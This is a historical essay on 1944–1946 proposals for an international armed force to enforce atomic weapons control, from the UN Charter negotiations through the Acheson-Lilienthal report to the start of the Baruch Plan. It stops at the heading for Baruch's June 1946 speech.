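# Postwar designs for an international force to enforce atomic control

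## The armed force promised to the United Nations and the first atomic proposals, 1944–1945

Between 1944 and the early 1960s, governments and scholars drew up several plans for an armed force under an international body that could stop or punish a state for breaking an agreement. None of the planned forces came into being. The United Nations Charter of 1945 promised such a force to the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, people began to ask whether such a force could also police a ban on atomic weapons. The idea returned around 1960 in plans to abolish national armies almost entirely.

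Waqar Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* traces the search for peace through international control of aviation and then of atomic energy. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) reviews the book for lessons on governing artificial intelligence.

### What a ban on atomic weapons has to do

Natural uranium is mostly a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. The lighter one, uranium-235, sustains the chain reaction that drives both reactors and bombs, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent of the metal. An enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, while an efficient bomb needs about 90 per cent. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in a reactor when the heavier isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the used fuel. The Hiroshima bomb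 contained enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb plutonium. Uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain the chain reaction is usually called fissionable material.

A country that builds enrichment plants and reactors for electricity has built much of what it needs for weapons. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can enrich the uranium further until it is usable in a bomb, and a uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs. Fissionable material made for weapons can also be used to generate power. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, suggested that the United States might stop making bombs but continue making fissionable material and store it in bars for future power plants. According to OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy,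 they thought this would help to prove American good will. A suspicious foreign government could have objected that fissionable material is the part of a bomb that takes longest to make.

A ban involves three separate tasks. Somebody has to detect a violation, which in the atomic case means noticing that material has moved from a power programme to a weapons programme. Somebody with authority has to decide that it is a violation and not an accident or a bookkeeping dispute. And somebody has to stop the violator, by force if milder measures fail. Success at one task does not make up for failure at another. Inspectors achieve little if the state they have caught can vote down their finding, and a bomber squadron is useless if nobody knows where the hidden plant is. All three tasks must also be completed before the state can turn the diverted material into a bomb.

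The diplomats who designed the UN's armed force in 1944 hardly thought about detection. They had in mind armies crossing borders, which can be detected without inspectors.

### From the air police to Dumbarton Oaks

The idea that aircraft could keep the peace by themselves was older than the UN. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, the French government proposed reserving the heaviest bombers for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In Britain, the Liberal politician David Davies campaigned through the 1930s for an international police force with a strong air arm. Air power appealed because aircraft could arrive within hours, needed few men, and did not require garrisons in foreign countries. During the war, former President Herbert Hoover said in an interview carried by The Harvard Crimson that the victors should strip the Axis powers of their aircraft factories and organise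 an international air police, because "planes alone" could do the job.

The idea of an international force came up for negotiation at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington where American, British and Soviet delegates met from 21 August 1944 to draft a plan for the new organisation. (Chinese delegates replaced the Soviet delegates for the last week or so, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not sit with them.) According to the State Department's *Index* to the conference papers, the Soviet government had sent its memorandum ahead on 12 August. Four days later, *International Air Corps* (1944), in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail, reported that the Soviet government thought an international police force impractical but wanted an air corps of volunteers from all nations.

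The conference papers point to a more modest proposal, which Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, explained to Edward Stettinius, the American Under Secretary of State, at Dumbarton Oaks. According to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, Stettinius asked whether Gromyko meant a new uniform and a special insignia under an officer of the Council. "Not at all", Gromyko answered. Each of the four powers would put aircraft at the Council's disposal, and a British, a Soviet and an American plane would fly together under one command. Such units were later called national contingents, meaning units that a country lends to an international force but that stay part of its own army, navy or air force. Gromyko wanted forces that could move without waiting days for each government's permission.

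Stettinius replied that this would need more study, because the US Constitution gave the Senate a say. The disagreement was less about aeroplanes than about whether a national government or legislature could approve or reject the Council's order after it had been given.

The Soviet position was not entirely consistent. On the eighth day Admiral Willson offered the American formula, under which every state would keep a fixed quota of air, sea and land forces ready to move on the Council's order. The British agreed. The Soviet delegates asked whether the formula would rule out an international air corps under the Council's direct control, which seems to go beyond what Gromyko had described. The Americans answered that their version went further, since it also covered ships and troops. Stettinius's *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* adds that the Soviet group wanted a few days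 to think about it. In early September Gromyko told Roosevelt at the White House that Moscow would drop the term "international air force", or the whole original proposal, if the Americans seriously objected. Stettinius noted that Gromyko now saw the issue as a matter of finding the right words. Stettinius's *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* for the eighteenth day still listed the air force as an open item, though he did not expect it to block agreement. The final agreed text provided for national air contingents held ready for joint action.

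The British also rejected an international police force, according to a New York Times story that the Press Association cabled to New Zealand as *World Security League*, but they proposed enlarging the committee through which the British and American chiefs of staff were running the war. The proposal met with general agreement and became the Military Staff Committee.

Dolff (2010), in *The Creation of the United Nations Organization*, argues that Moscow wanted a working force, contrary to an older school of Western historians who held that Stalin lost interest in the organisation once he had a veto. In Dolff's account, the Soviet Union had lost some 25 million people and wanted a body able to crush an aggressor quickly, so it pressed for an air force and for the right to compel small states to provide bases. But it also expected to be the only socialist state among capitalist ones, and it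 wanted a guarantee that nobody could use the force against it. The papers support Dolff on both points and show that the guarantee mattered more than the air force. Gromyko told Stettinius that the air force was less important to him than the voting rules, and he later offered to give it up but did not change his position on voting.

Roosevelt argued that a great power should not vote on its own dispute, just as in America husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never vote on it. In a message of 14 September, reprinted in *America at war! (1941–)*, Stalin still insisted that the Council act only when all four powers agreed, even in a matter that concerned one of them. The Yalta conference of February 1945 reached a compromise. A great power that was party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but would vote when the Council turned to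 force.

### The Charter machinery

The four governments published their proposals in October 1944. Their first stated purpose was to take "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace and acts of aggression, according to the text reproduced in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks* (1944). Fifty nations turned the proposals into the Charter at San Francisco the following spring.

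Under Article 39, the Council first determines whether there is a threat to the peace or a breach of it. The Dumbarton Oaks delegates had tentatively agreed that it should decide this case by case, according to Stettinius's *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* for the ninth day. No list of offences triggers action automatically. If the Council considers that measures short of force, such as a trade embargo, are inadequate or have already failed, Article 42 allows it to take whatever action by air, sea or land is necessary to restore peace, including a blockade.

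The forces for this were to come from members under Article 43, which commits them all to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". These agreements were to be treaties between the Council and individual members, or groups of them, fixing the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location. The Council was to start negotiating them as soon as possible, and each signatory would then ratify them under its own constitution.

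Article 43 commits members only to promise forces later, through special agreements. Until a member ratifies one, the Council has no specific units from that member to call on. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a study of how UN organs have applied the article, records that members never concluded any of these agreements because the permanent members could not agree on the general terms.

Article 45 preserved part of the Soviet proposal for an international air corps. It requires members to hold national air contingents immediately available for combined action, so that the UN can take urgent military measures. The Council determines the contingents' strength and readiness, but only within the limits of the special agreements. The only part of the force meant to act quickly therefore had to wait for the same agreements as the rest.

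Article 47 creates the Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the Security Council's permanent members or their representatives. The Committee advises the Council on military questions and is responsible, under the Council, for the strategic direction of any forces the Council receives. The drafters left the question of who would command those forces in the field for later.

All of this is subject to the voting rule in Article 27. The Council of 1945 had eleven members, five of them permanent: China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any decision beyond procedure needed seven votes, including those of all five. Each permanent member can therefore block enforcement by refusing its vote, a power known as the veto. Under the Yalta compromise, it can do so even when it is itself the accused. This seriously weakened any ban on atomic weapons,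 because the first five countries to test them turned out to be the five permanent members.

The drafters foresaw a gap before the special agreements took effect. At Dumbarton Oaks, Sir Alexander Cadogan, the chief British delegate, had worried about who would enforce the German surrender terms in the meantime. Article 106, in the text that the State Department printed among Truman's papers, requires the five powers to consult one another about joint action on the UN's behalf until the agreements are in force. Any such action depends on all five agreeing.

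The United Nations Participation Act of 20 December 1945 was the American answer to Stettinius's constitutional problem. The President could negotiate a special agreement, but Congress had to approve it by statute or joint resolution. He could then supply the forces it listed whenever the Council called for them under Article 42, without asking Congress again. The Act did not authorize him to supply anything beyond that list. This was a sensible bargain, and it met Gromyko's point about delay, because Congress would consent once, in advance, to a known quantity of force. But no agreement existed yet, and no American unit could come under the Council's orders by this route until Congress had approved one.

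### The first atomic proposals

Almost nobody at Dumbarton Oaks or San Francisco knew about the bomb. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the bomb project, was one of the few Americans thinking about both the bomb and an international force. In May 1944 he handwrote a scheme in which an international commission would hold an atomic arsenal in Canada, guarded by an air force and 10,000 men, and could use it against any nation that pursued a weapon of its own. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, a history of the idea of a nuclear-armed UN, reports that Conant kept the paper to himself. By October 1945 Conant was less enthusiastic about the idea. He wrote to a friend that such a force might fall under the control of some leader or ideology, and that one would want to be sure it had only enough bombs to destroy a few cities.

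Harold Stassen made the idea public at a dinner in New York on 8 November 1945. He was a former governor of Minnesota, a naval captain and a member of the American delegation at San Francisco, and he wanted to be president. He proposed amending Article 43 to give the Security Council its own air force of five bomber and ten fighter squadrons, staffed by volunteers and funded by a tax on international travel. No nationality would supply more than a fifth of the volunteers. The United States would supply atomic bombs to five bases around the world. All production would then end, and making a bomb would become a crime against mankind. A UN commission of scientists would inspect every country, including the United States.

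Reports of the time disagree about the number of bombs, but 25 is almost certainly right. TIME gave that figure, and so does Musto, at five for each bomber squadron. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Bombs for World Air Force* (1945), based on a cable of the same day, gives 75, which is five for each of the fifteen squadrons. Someone relaying the report probably included the fighter squadrons, though fighters could not have carried a bomb of several tons.

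Stassen's plan was unusually complete among those circulating that autumn. Inspectors would detect violations, an air force would stop them, and the Security Council would decide whether to act, with the veto intact. A reporter for The Washington Post promptly asked how anyone would use the force over a permanent member's objection. TIME remarked that Stassen had left Russia out of his equation.

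Other critics objected to the atomic bomb as a means of enforcement. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on the bomb, asked people to suppose that the American government was the violator. He argued that a UN atomic strike on its factories would kill a very large number of innocent people and unite the whole country against the UN. He told the Senate that he would rather face policemen with sidearms who could arrest him than have his entire city threatened for the same offence. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had also worked on the bomb, told senators that a weapon for destroying cities was not a police weapon. George Fielding Eliot, a retired general, worried that some 5,000 guardians would hold the power of life and death over everyone else.

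Stassen replied that if nobody had bombs, the first state to cheat, however small, could dictate to the great powers, whereas bombs at five scattered bases would survive any surprise attack. This argument works for a state that already has a weapon and threatens to use it. It is much weaker in the more common case of a half-finished plant or a shipment that inspectors cannot account for, where the Council would have had to choose between destroying a city and doing very little.

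Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, had already considered the veto. The U.S. Naval Institute's *America and World Affairs* recalled in December that British policy had at first seemed to favour sharing atomic information with the other members of the Security Council, once Moscow had satisfactorily explained its aims. In private Attlee was far less trusting. In a top-secret memorandum of 5 November, quoted by Musto, he told his cabinet that a great power could use the veto to shield a small aggressor or to protect itself, and that in the second case nobody could lawfully authorise the bomb's use. He also believed that the Soviet Union and France would build bombs whatever they signed, and he wanted Britain to have its own. The Truman administration rejected the Stassen plan as well, partly because of practical doubts and partly to keep the American monopoly.

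The governments agreed on less. Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, had urged Truman in September to approach the Soviets directly and offer to stop work on atomic weapons if they did the same. The cabinet was unenthusiastic, and polls that month found about 70 per cent of the public against sharing atomic secrets. Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred a plan from Bush, partly because it went through the UN and put off direct dealings with Moscow. Under the plan, nations would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange industrial knowledge under an inspection system, and give up atomic weapons only at the end. According to OSTI, Bush also drafted most of the declaration that Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, issued in Washington on 15 November 1945.

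The three leaders called for a UN commission to propose ways of exchanging information, eliminating atomic weapons "from national armaments", and setting up safeguards, the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody is diverting material to weapons. One reporter heard from people close to the drafting that the word "national" would allow for something like Stassen's air force later. The leaders acknowledged that no system of safeguards would "of itself provide an effective guarantee" against a nation bent on aggression. They said that only preventing war could give complete protection, and they looked to the UN to do that.

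The leaders conceded that inspection could not stop a determined violator, so some further measure would be needed. They pointed to the Security Council, but its troops depended on treaties that had not yet been written, and any of five governments could block its orders.

In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to sponsor the commission together. Its members would be the states on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Soviets requested and won one substantial change, making the commission answer to the Council on security matters. This extended the veto to atomic control. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. By then Byrnes had appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission.

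## The Acheson-Lilienthal report and control without a police force, early 1946

Byrnes had appointed Acheson's committee on 7 January 1946. Its other members were Bush, Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting they agreed that they could not judge safeguards apart from a plan, and that writing one needed people who could give it most of their time. On 23 January they gave the job to a Board of Consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The other four members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; Chester Barnard, president of a telephone company; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice president at Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric.

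They worked for more than seven weeks, visiting Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and questioning scientists, geologists and industrial experts. By their own account, they began with very different views and expected only to list alternatives. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international agency should own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make fissionable material.

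The Board and the committee argued over several drafts. According to *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's 1972 study for Congress, Conant and Groves thought the first draft played down inspection too much, and Lilienthal readily made changes. McCloy wondered whether the plan might help open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not believe a scheme for atomic control could settle the larger quarrel with Moscow.

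### Why inspectors were not enough

All five members of the Board eventually rejected the plan they had started with, which was also where most people started that winter. Under that plan, nations would promise not to build bombs but would go on running their own reactors and enrichment plants, subject to foreign inspection.

The Board's case was partly technical. Inspectors would have to watch every step from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough, and they would have to understand each plant as well as the people who ran it. An agency that only inspected would do no research of its own and would soon fall behind. The Board remarked that nobody can look intelligently for a factory if he has never heard of the principle on which it works. An operator who found a new method and meant to cheat with it would keep it secret.

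A diffusion plant enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The Board also cited a discouraging estimate that guarding one nationally run diffusion plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, questioning anyone regardless of rank and tracking where scientists, and probably students, were working, and they would see industrial secrets. Sooner or later somebody would threaten or bribe an inspector, or be accused of it, and each incident would become a quarrel between governments. The Board expected Americans to find all this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

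The Board also doubted that good people would take the job. A purely negative police force might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Airlines, by contrast, attracted able young staff because their business was growing. This is the weakest part of the case, because banks and tax offices find competent auditors for work that is just as dull, and the Board offered little support beyond the comparison.

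National rivalry mattered most. If each country ran its own atomic industry, each could make bombs and would know that its neighbours could too. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start cheating, even if the suspicion was false. Uranium made this worse, because countries were already competing for the few places known to have rich deposits. Barnard and colleagues expected the rivalry over uranium to become far more intense than the existing one over oil. More inspectors would not end the rivalry, since the plants that caused the fear would still be under national control.

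From this the Board drew up six criteria for a workable plan. It should reduce enforcement to a manageable size. It should give clear danger signals early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to act. It should provide security if it worked and leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure if it collapsed. It should develop the useful side of atomic energy as well as suppress the harmful side. It should cope with new dangers. And it should rely on international action and minimize national rivalry in dangerous work. The second and third criteria reflect the Board's approach to force, which assumed that the plan might fail and that the other nations would then have to protect themselves.

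### What the agency would own

The Board called its proposed agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a subsidiary of the United Nations with an international staff and a charter that governments would negotiate. Only the Authority could lawfully do anything dangerous in the atomic field. Nations and private firms could do the rest, some of it under licence.

Such a division requires a way to tell dangerous work from safe work, and the physics made this easier. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Controlling uranium therefore meant controlling the whole field. Geologists believed that rich ores formed only under special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. They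 were too optimistic. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium where nobody in 1946 had expected it.

The Board called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and making a weapon from that. A uranium mine was dangerous by this definition, even though a mine alone cannot produce a bomb.

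The Authority would first survey the world for uranium and thorium, buy or lease every useful deposit, work the mines and run the refineries. It would then build and operate the enrichment plants, the reactors that make plutonium and the chemical plants that extract it. The reactors give off a great deal of heat. Once engineers had learned to generate electricity from it, the Authority could hand over the power at the plant to the host country, which would distribute it.

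Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The Board thought ignorance was more dangerous than the research, because staff who knew nothing about bombs might fail to recognise a new way of making one. They also had to keep redrawing the boundary between dangerous and safe work as the science changed.

Governments could obtain licences for small reactors for research, small reactors for making radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually large reactors for power. The Authority would check each design and lease out the fuel. It might require power reactors to have permanent structural parts of iron or lead, so that the operator could not insert uranium to breed plutonium. Licensed reactors would need fuel that only the dangerous plants could make, and making that fuel would release about as much energy as using it. The Board therefore expected about half of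 all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

The Authority would denature the leased fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, making the material unfit for bombs but still usable in reactors. Chemists cannot separate the two isotopes by ordinary means, so a government that wanted the original material back would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The Board estimated that a country diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

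The public made too much of denaturing. On 9 April the Department of State (1946) released a clarification signed by twelve experts from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas. They thought that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it already had a plant, perhaps a secret one, it might need only months. In some cases denaturing would make a bomb much weaker but not prevent it. The experts still expected denaturing to be useful within the Board's scheme, but said it could not provide safety on its own. In 1972, Wu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in practice.

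### Danger signals

Under the Board's plan, a national uranium mine would be a violation from the day it opened. An ordinary ban would allow the mine, and an inspector would have to show that its ore was on its way to a bomb. The Board called a national mine a "red light" and stressed that nobody would have to wait for evidence of misuse. A national enrichment plant or plutonium reactor would be the same kind of danger signal, as would any interference with a plant belonging to the Authority.

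The Board's best idea was to make the mere existence of such a plant the offence. Governments can argue for months about what a plant is for, which gives a violator time. Under the Board's rule, they could argue only about whether the plant existed. The danger signal would not help them decide how to respond.

The Board admitted that a government could use camouflage or a remote site to make any single operation very hard to find. But it thought a whole programme, from mine to bomb, on a scale large enough to threaten anyone, would involve too many large and distinctive operations to stay secret. The Authority's staff would also live and work in many countries as geologists, plant operators and advisers to licensed reactors. The Board expected an engineer who came to help with a reactor to learn more about it than an official who came only to check. It planned systematic, large-scale inspection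 only for raw materials.

If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence adequate, they might ask the government to let the Authority in. The Board thought this intruded little enough on sovereignty to be practical, but conceded that the idea raised "a host of questions". One of them is what would happen if the government refused. The Board could have proposed treating a refusal as a danger signal in itself, but it did not.

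### A token guard and a strategic balance

The plan would have put plants able to make bomb material inside countries that might one day want bombs. Conant's secret scheme of 1944 and Stassen's public one of 1945 had both relied on international garrisons. The Board, however, did not think that the Authority could defend its plants by force against "the overwhelming power of the nation" around them. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it "could be little more than a token". A few hundred soldiers can keep thieves out of an enrichment plant, but not the army of the country whose roads, railways and power lines supply it.

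For protection, the charter would instead contain a plan for spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. The Board called this a strategic balance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives it priority over economics. Security would decide which countries received production plants, and a country chosen for one could then pick the site to suit its own needs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small, denature them where it could, and choose the least dangerous designs. The Board estimated that, with these measures, a country that seized plants or stocks would need "a year or more" to build enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

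An example with invented numbers shows how the other countries could use that interval. Suppose the Authority runs twelve production plants, three in each of four countries, A, B, C and D. Once a government has converted a plant and built a bomb factory to go with it, the plant yields material for one bomb a month. Conversion takes twelve months. A's army seizes the three plants in A, which have only a token guard.

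A has no bombs that morning and will have none for a year. During that year B, C and D could attack with ordinary weapons and try to capture or wreck the plants before they produced anything. They could blockade A while negotiating. They could also take over the plants on their own territory and start making bombs themselves. The table shows this last course, first if they act one month after the seizure and then if they wait six months.

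| Months after the seizure | Bombs held by A | Bombs held by B, C and D together if they act after one month | Bombs held by B, C and D together if they act after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 18 | 45 | 0 |
| 24 | 36 | 99 | 54 |

If the other three countries act quickly, A makes only three bombs before they begin to make their own. If they wait six months, A makes eighteen and is the world's only atomic power during that time. The distribution of the plants matters as much as speed. If nine of the twelve plants were in A and one in each of the other countries, A would make nine bombs a month to their combined three, and acting quickly would not protect them for long.

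The table also counts B, C and D as one side, which may be optimistic. If D were A's ally, each side would have six plants and the result would be an even arms race.

### The claim that the report was silent on enforcement

Historians often describe the plan as if it left out enforcement. Gosling (1999) writes in his official history, *The Manhattan Project*, that the plan "had intentionally remained silent on enforcement". The Department of Energy's web history *international control*, which partly adapts his text, makes the same statement.

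The first of the Board's six criteria concerned enforcement. The Board considered an armed guard and explained why it would not rely on one. It specified the events that should prompt other states to act, and it wanted the plants distributed so that those states would have the means to do so. In one passage it wrote that an illegal plutonium reactor called for preventive action by "an international agency", but it did not say which agency or with what forces.

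The Board proposed no penalties and no procedure for imposing them, and it did not address the veto. Wu reports that Conant had warned the members at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and that one member thought it would be presumptuous for technical consultants to advise on such a political subject. The members expected that a violation would probably lead to war, but they did not discuss who would start or direct it. Acheson and Conant described the plan mainly as a "warning device", and Lilienthal later accepted that description.

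Leaving sanctions to the Security Council in March 1946 meant relying on a body that had no troops and in which the violator might hold a veto. This gives the words "alone or in concert" some importance. B, C and D could start converting their own plants without a Council vote, so the warning would be useful to them even if the UN did nothing.

### How well the design would have held

If one country tried to make bombs, the remedy was for its rivals to make them too. Within a year or two of a seizure, several countries would have atomic arsenals, and some would have got their plants and trained staff from the Authority. The Board could have replied that this prospect would itself discourage a seizure, and that an even start was better than a secret race which one side had already won. That reply is reasonable as long as the facts are clear and governments stay calm. But if a riot closes a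 plant in one country for two weeks, its neighbours, knowing that a six-month delay could be disastrous, must consider taking over their own plants as a precaution. If one does, the rest have a real danger signal to respond to.

If A built a hidden plant, its twelve months would begin before anyone else knew, and the others might not discover the plant until the tenth month or later. They would start well behind, though still better off than under a plain ban, because they could take over Authority plants. If A had bought its fissionable material instead of making it, the others would have no quick way to catch up. Wu remarks that the Board seems to have given little thought to a black market in such material.

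States without a production plant would gain much less from the balance. Such plants are enormous, and the Authority would surely have built them in only a few countries. A small state next to A could not respond to the seizure by making bombs. It would have to hope that B, C or D cared enough to protect it, which was roughly its position before the plan. The Board itself assured only "the major powers" that they would have no reason to feel insecure if the Authority spread its plants and stocks properly.

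There was no balance at the beginning, because in 1946 the large production plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, and the bomb laboratory were all in the United States. The Board acknowledged that other nations had no security against atomic attack except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own.

The Board had wanted to say very little about how to get from that situation to a balanced one, but Acheson's committee insisted on more. According to Wu, Bush argued that the United States had sent its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson saw the first stage as a test, and there would be no second stage if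 it revealed bad faith. The consultants feared that a timetable would write distrust of other nations into the plan and make it look like an American product, but they wrote the section because they reasoned that somebody else would if they didn't.

Under this timetable the Authority would take control of raw materials first, because nothing else could work until it had, then industrial plants, and finally explosives. The United States would release information in a similar order. American negotiators would first tell the UN Atomic Energy Commission enough for its members to understand the proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save as much as a year for a country otherwise able to arm itself in five. Once established, the Authority would receive most of the remaining science, then the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at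 the final stage. The United States could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan, and even after the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some point, but the committee left the date to the American government.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassures American readers that if the plan collapsed before the handover was complete, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This would hardly have reassured a Soviet reader, whose country would have to admit foreign geologists in the first stage, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage that nobody had yet fixed. If the Americans then changed their minds, no other country would have a comparable plant to take over. For several years, the plan would have offered some protection against every possible violator except the United States, the only country that already had the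 bomb.

The Board treated the timetable as a matter for bargaining, which would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it worked. That distinction is hard to defend, because the Board relied on strategic balance to protect the plants, and there would be no balance until the handover was well advanced. There was little room for a faster handover, however, because members of Congress had repeatedly obtained assurances from Truman that he would release no atomic information before safeguards existed. The Board expected the American lead to shrink within five to twenty years, with or without the plan. Bush and Conant had guessed in 1945 that the Soviet Union needed three or four years to build a bomb, and Groves had guessed twenty. The first Soviet test came in 1949, so a slow handover might still have been under way when the American monopoly ended.

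Soviet negotiators later rejected international ownership itself as interference in their internal affairs, but the first changes to the plan came from the American side. When the State Department published the report on 28 March, Byrnes presented it as a basis for public discussion, not as policy. Truman had by then chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States at the UN, and Baruch wanted to add penalties that no veto could block.

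## The Baruch Plan and punishment without a veto, March to August 1946

Truman appointed Baruch on 18 March 1946, ten days before the State Department released the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties. Congress had not yet settled who would run atomic energy in the United States, and many members feared that the administration would give information away. According to Wu, the administration apparently hoped that Baruch's reputation would give it more room to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing, once the committee had written assurance that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress.

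Baruch resented the publication of the report because it might reduce him to a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and he relaxed only when Truman and Byrnes convinced him that his own views would count. He brought in two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, along with Fred Searls, a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope, a former newspaper editor. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's Board declined to stay on under him, partly to remain free to oppose him. Hancock did not want the scientists anyway, because he thought they were naturally "unbending" in their own field and tended to carry the habit into politics, where he believed it did harm.

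### The argument over penalties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had considered punishment before Baruch arrived. In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, a top-secret paper from early 1946, they argued that no inspection system could be perfect and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They therefore considered sanctions against a violator as vital as inspectors. But the veto would probably stop the UN from applying sanctions, so the other nations would have to consult at once and act without the UN. The Chiefs remarked that the UN system would obviously have broken down by then. They saw no complete remedy except a world state, which they thought out of reach. Until effective safeguards existed, they wanted forward bases from which American aircraft could bomb a possible enemy.

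On 5 April Oppenheimer went over the report with Baruch at Baruch's home. He said that the plan was entirely incompatible with the existing Soviet system, and that the United States should make an honourable offer and find out whether the Soviets had the will to cooperate. He also expected Americans to act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules. Hancock (1946), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, was not so sure. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, and he doubted that Americans would have gone to war even with official proof. He thought an atomic attack on a country merely for breaking an agreement would put a great strain on "the moral fibre of America", and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

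This was a serious objection to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, since a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. But it also weakens the case for penalties. If voters would not fight after a clear violation, naming the penalty in a treaty beforehand might make it more embarrassing to stay out, but it could not make them willing to fight.

The two groups argued about sanctions before the speech. Wu reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's people unanimously opposed them, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Baruch's team complained that the report offered a warning device rather than security. Lilienthal and Acheson replied that nobody could have absolute security.

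While drafting the report, one member of the group had explained the purpose of the warning by inventing a country called Ruritania. Its ruler, the Pooh-Bah, sends soldiers to seize a plant. While he is still working on a bomb, the other countries ask what has happened to their inspectors. When they get no satisfactory answer, they go to war with ordinary weapons, beginning with an air attack on the plant. Both groups therefore expected a violation to end in war, but they disagreed about whether a treaty should promise that response. Baruch considered penalties indispensable, though he knew they might put the United States "athwart of the veto power". He also wanted the American people to know how little the warning amounted to.

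On 24 May Baruch wrote to seven senior officers for advice. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, replied that the UN should outlaw the use of atomic bombs in war, except when a majority of the Security Council authorised it in retaliation for an unlawful atomic attack. He acknowledged that this meant repealing the veto "on this one particular problem" and that agreement would be hard to get. But he believed that even the most aggressive nations would hesitate if they faced almost certain retaliation in kind. He saw fear of punishment as the only promising way to make anyone want to comply.

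Leahy had specified the weapon and the event that would permit its use, which Baruch never did in public. But Leahy's rule applied only once somebody had used a bomb, so the Council could do nothing under it about a government that seized a plant or quietly built up a stockpile. The rule also required bombs to stay in existence. Leahy wanted no treaty limit on American production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their wartime enemies and inspectors had shown they could do their job.

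The other officers disagreed about sanctions. General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations, doubted that they would be effective or acceptable. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the army air forces, supported them. According to Wu, none of these opinions entered the discussions that settled the policy.

Baruch had originally hoped for total disarmament. He told Byrnes that nothing less could give a real guarantee, and Hancock and Eberstadt agreed. Byrnes thought it "a serious mistake" to include other weapons, and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on penalties partly to make up for this defeat. That is possible, although Hancock's April note shows that the team was worried about enforcement from its first weeks. Truman eventually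 approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto.

### The speech of 14 June

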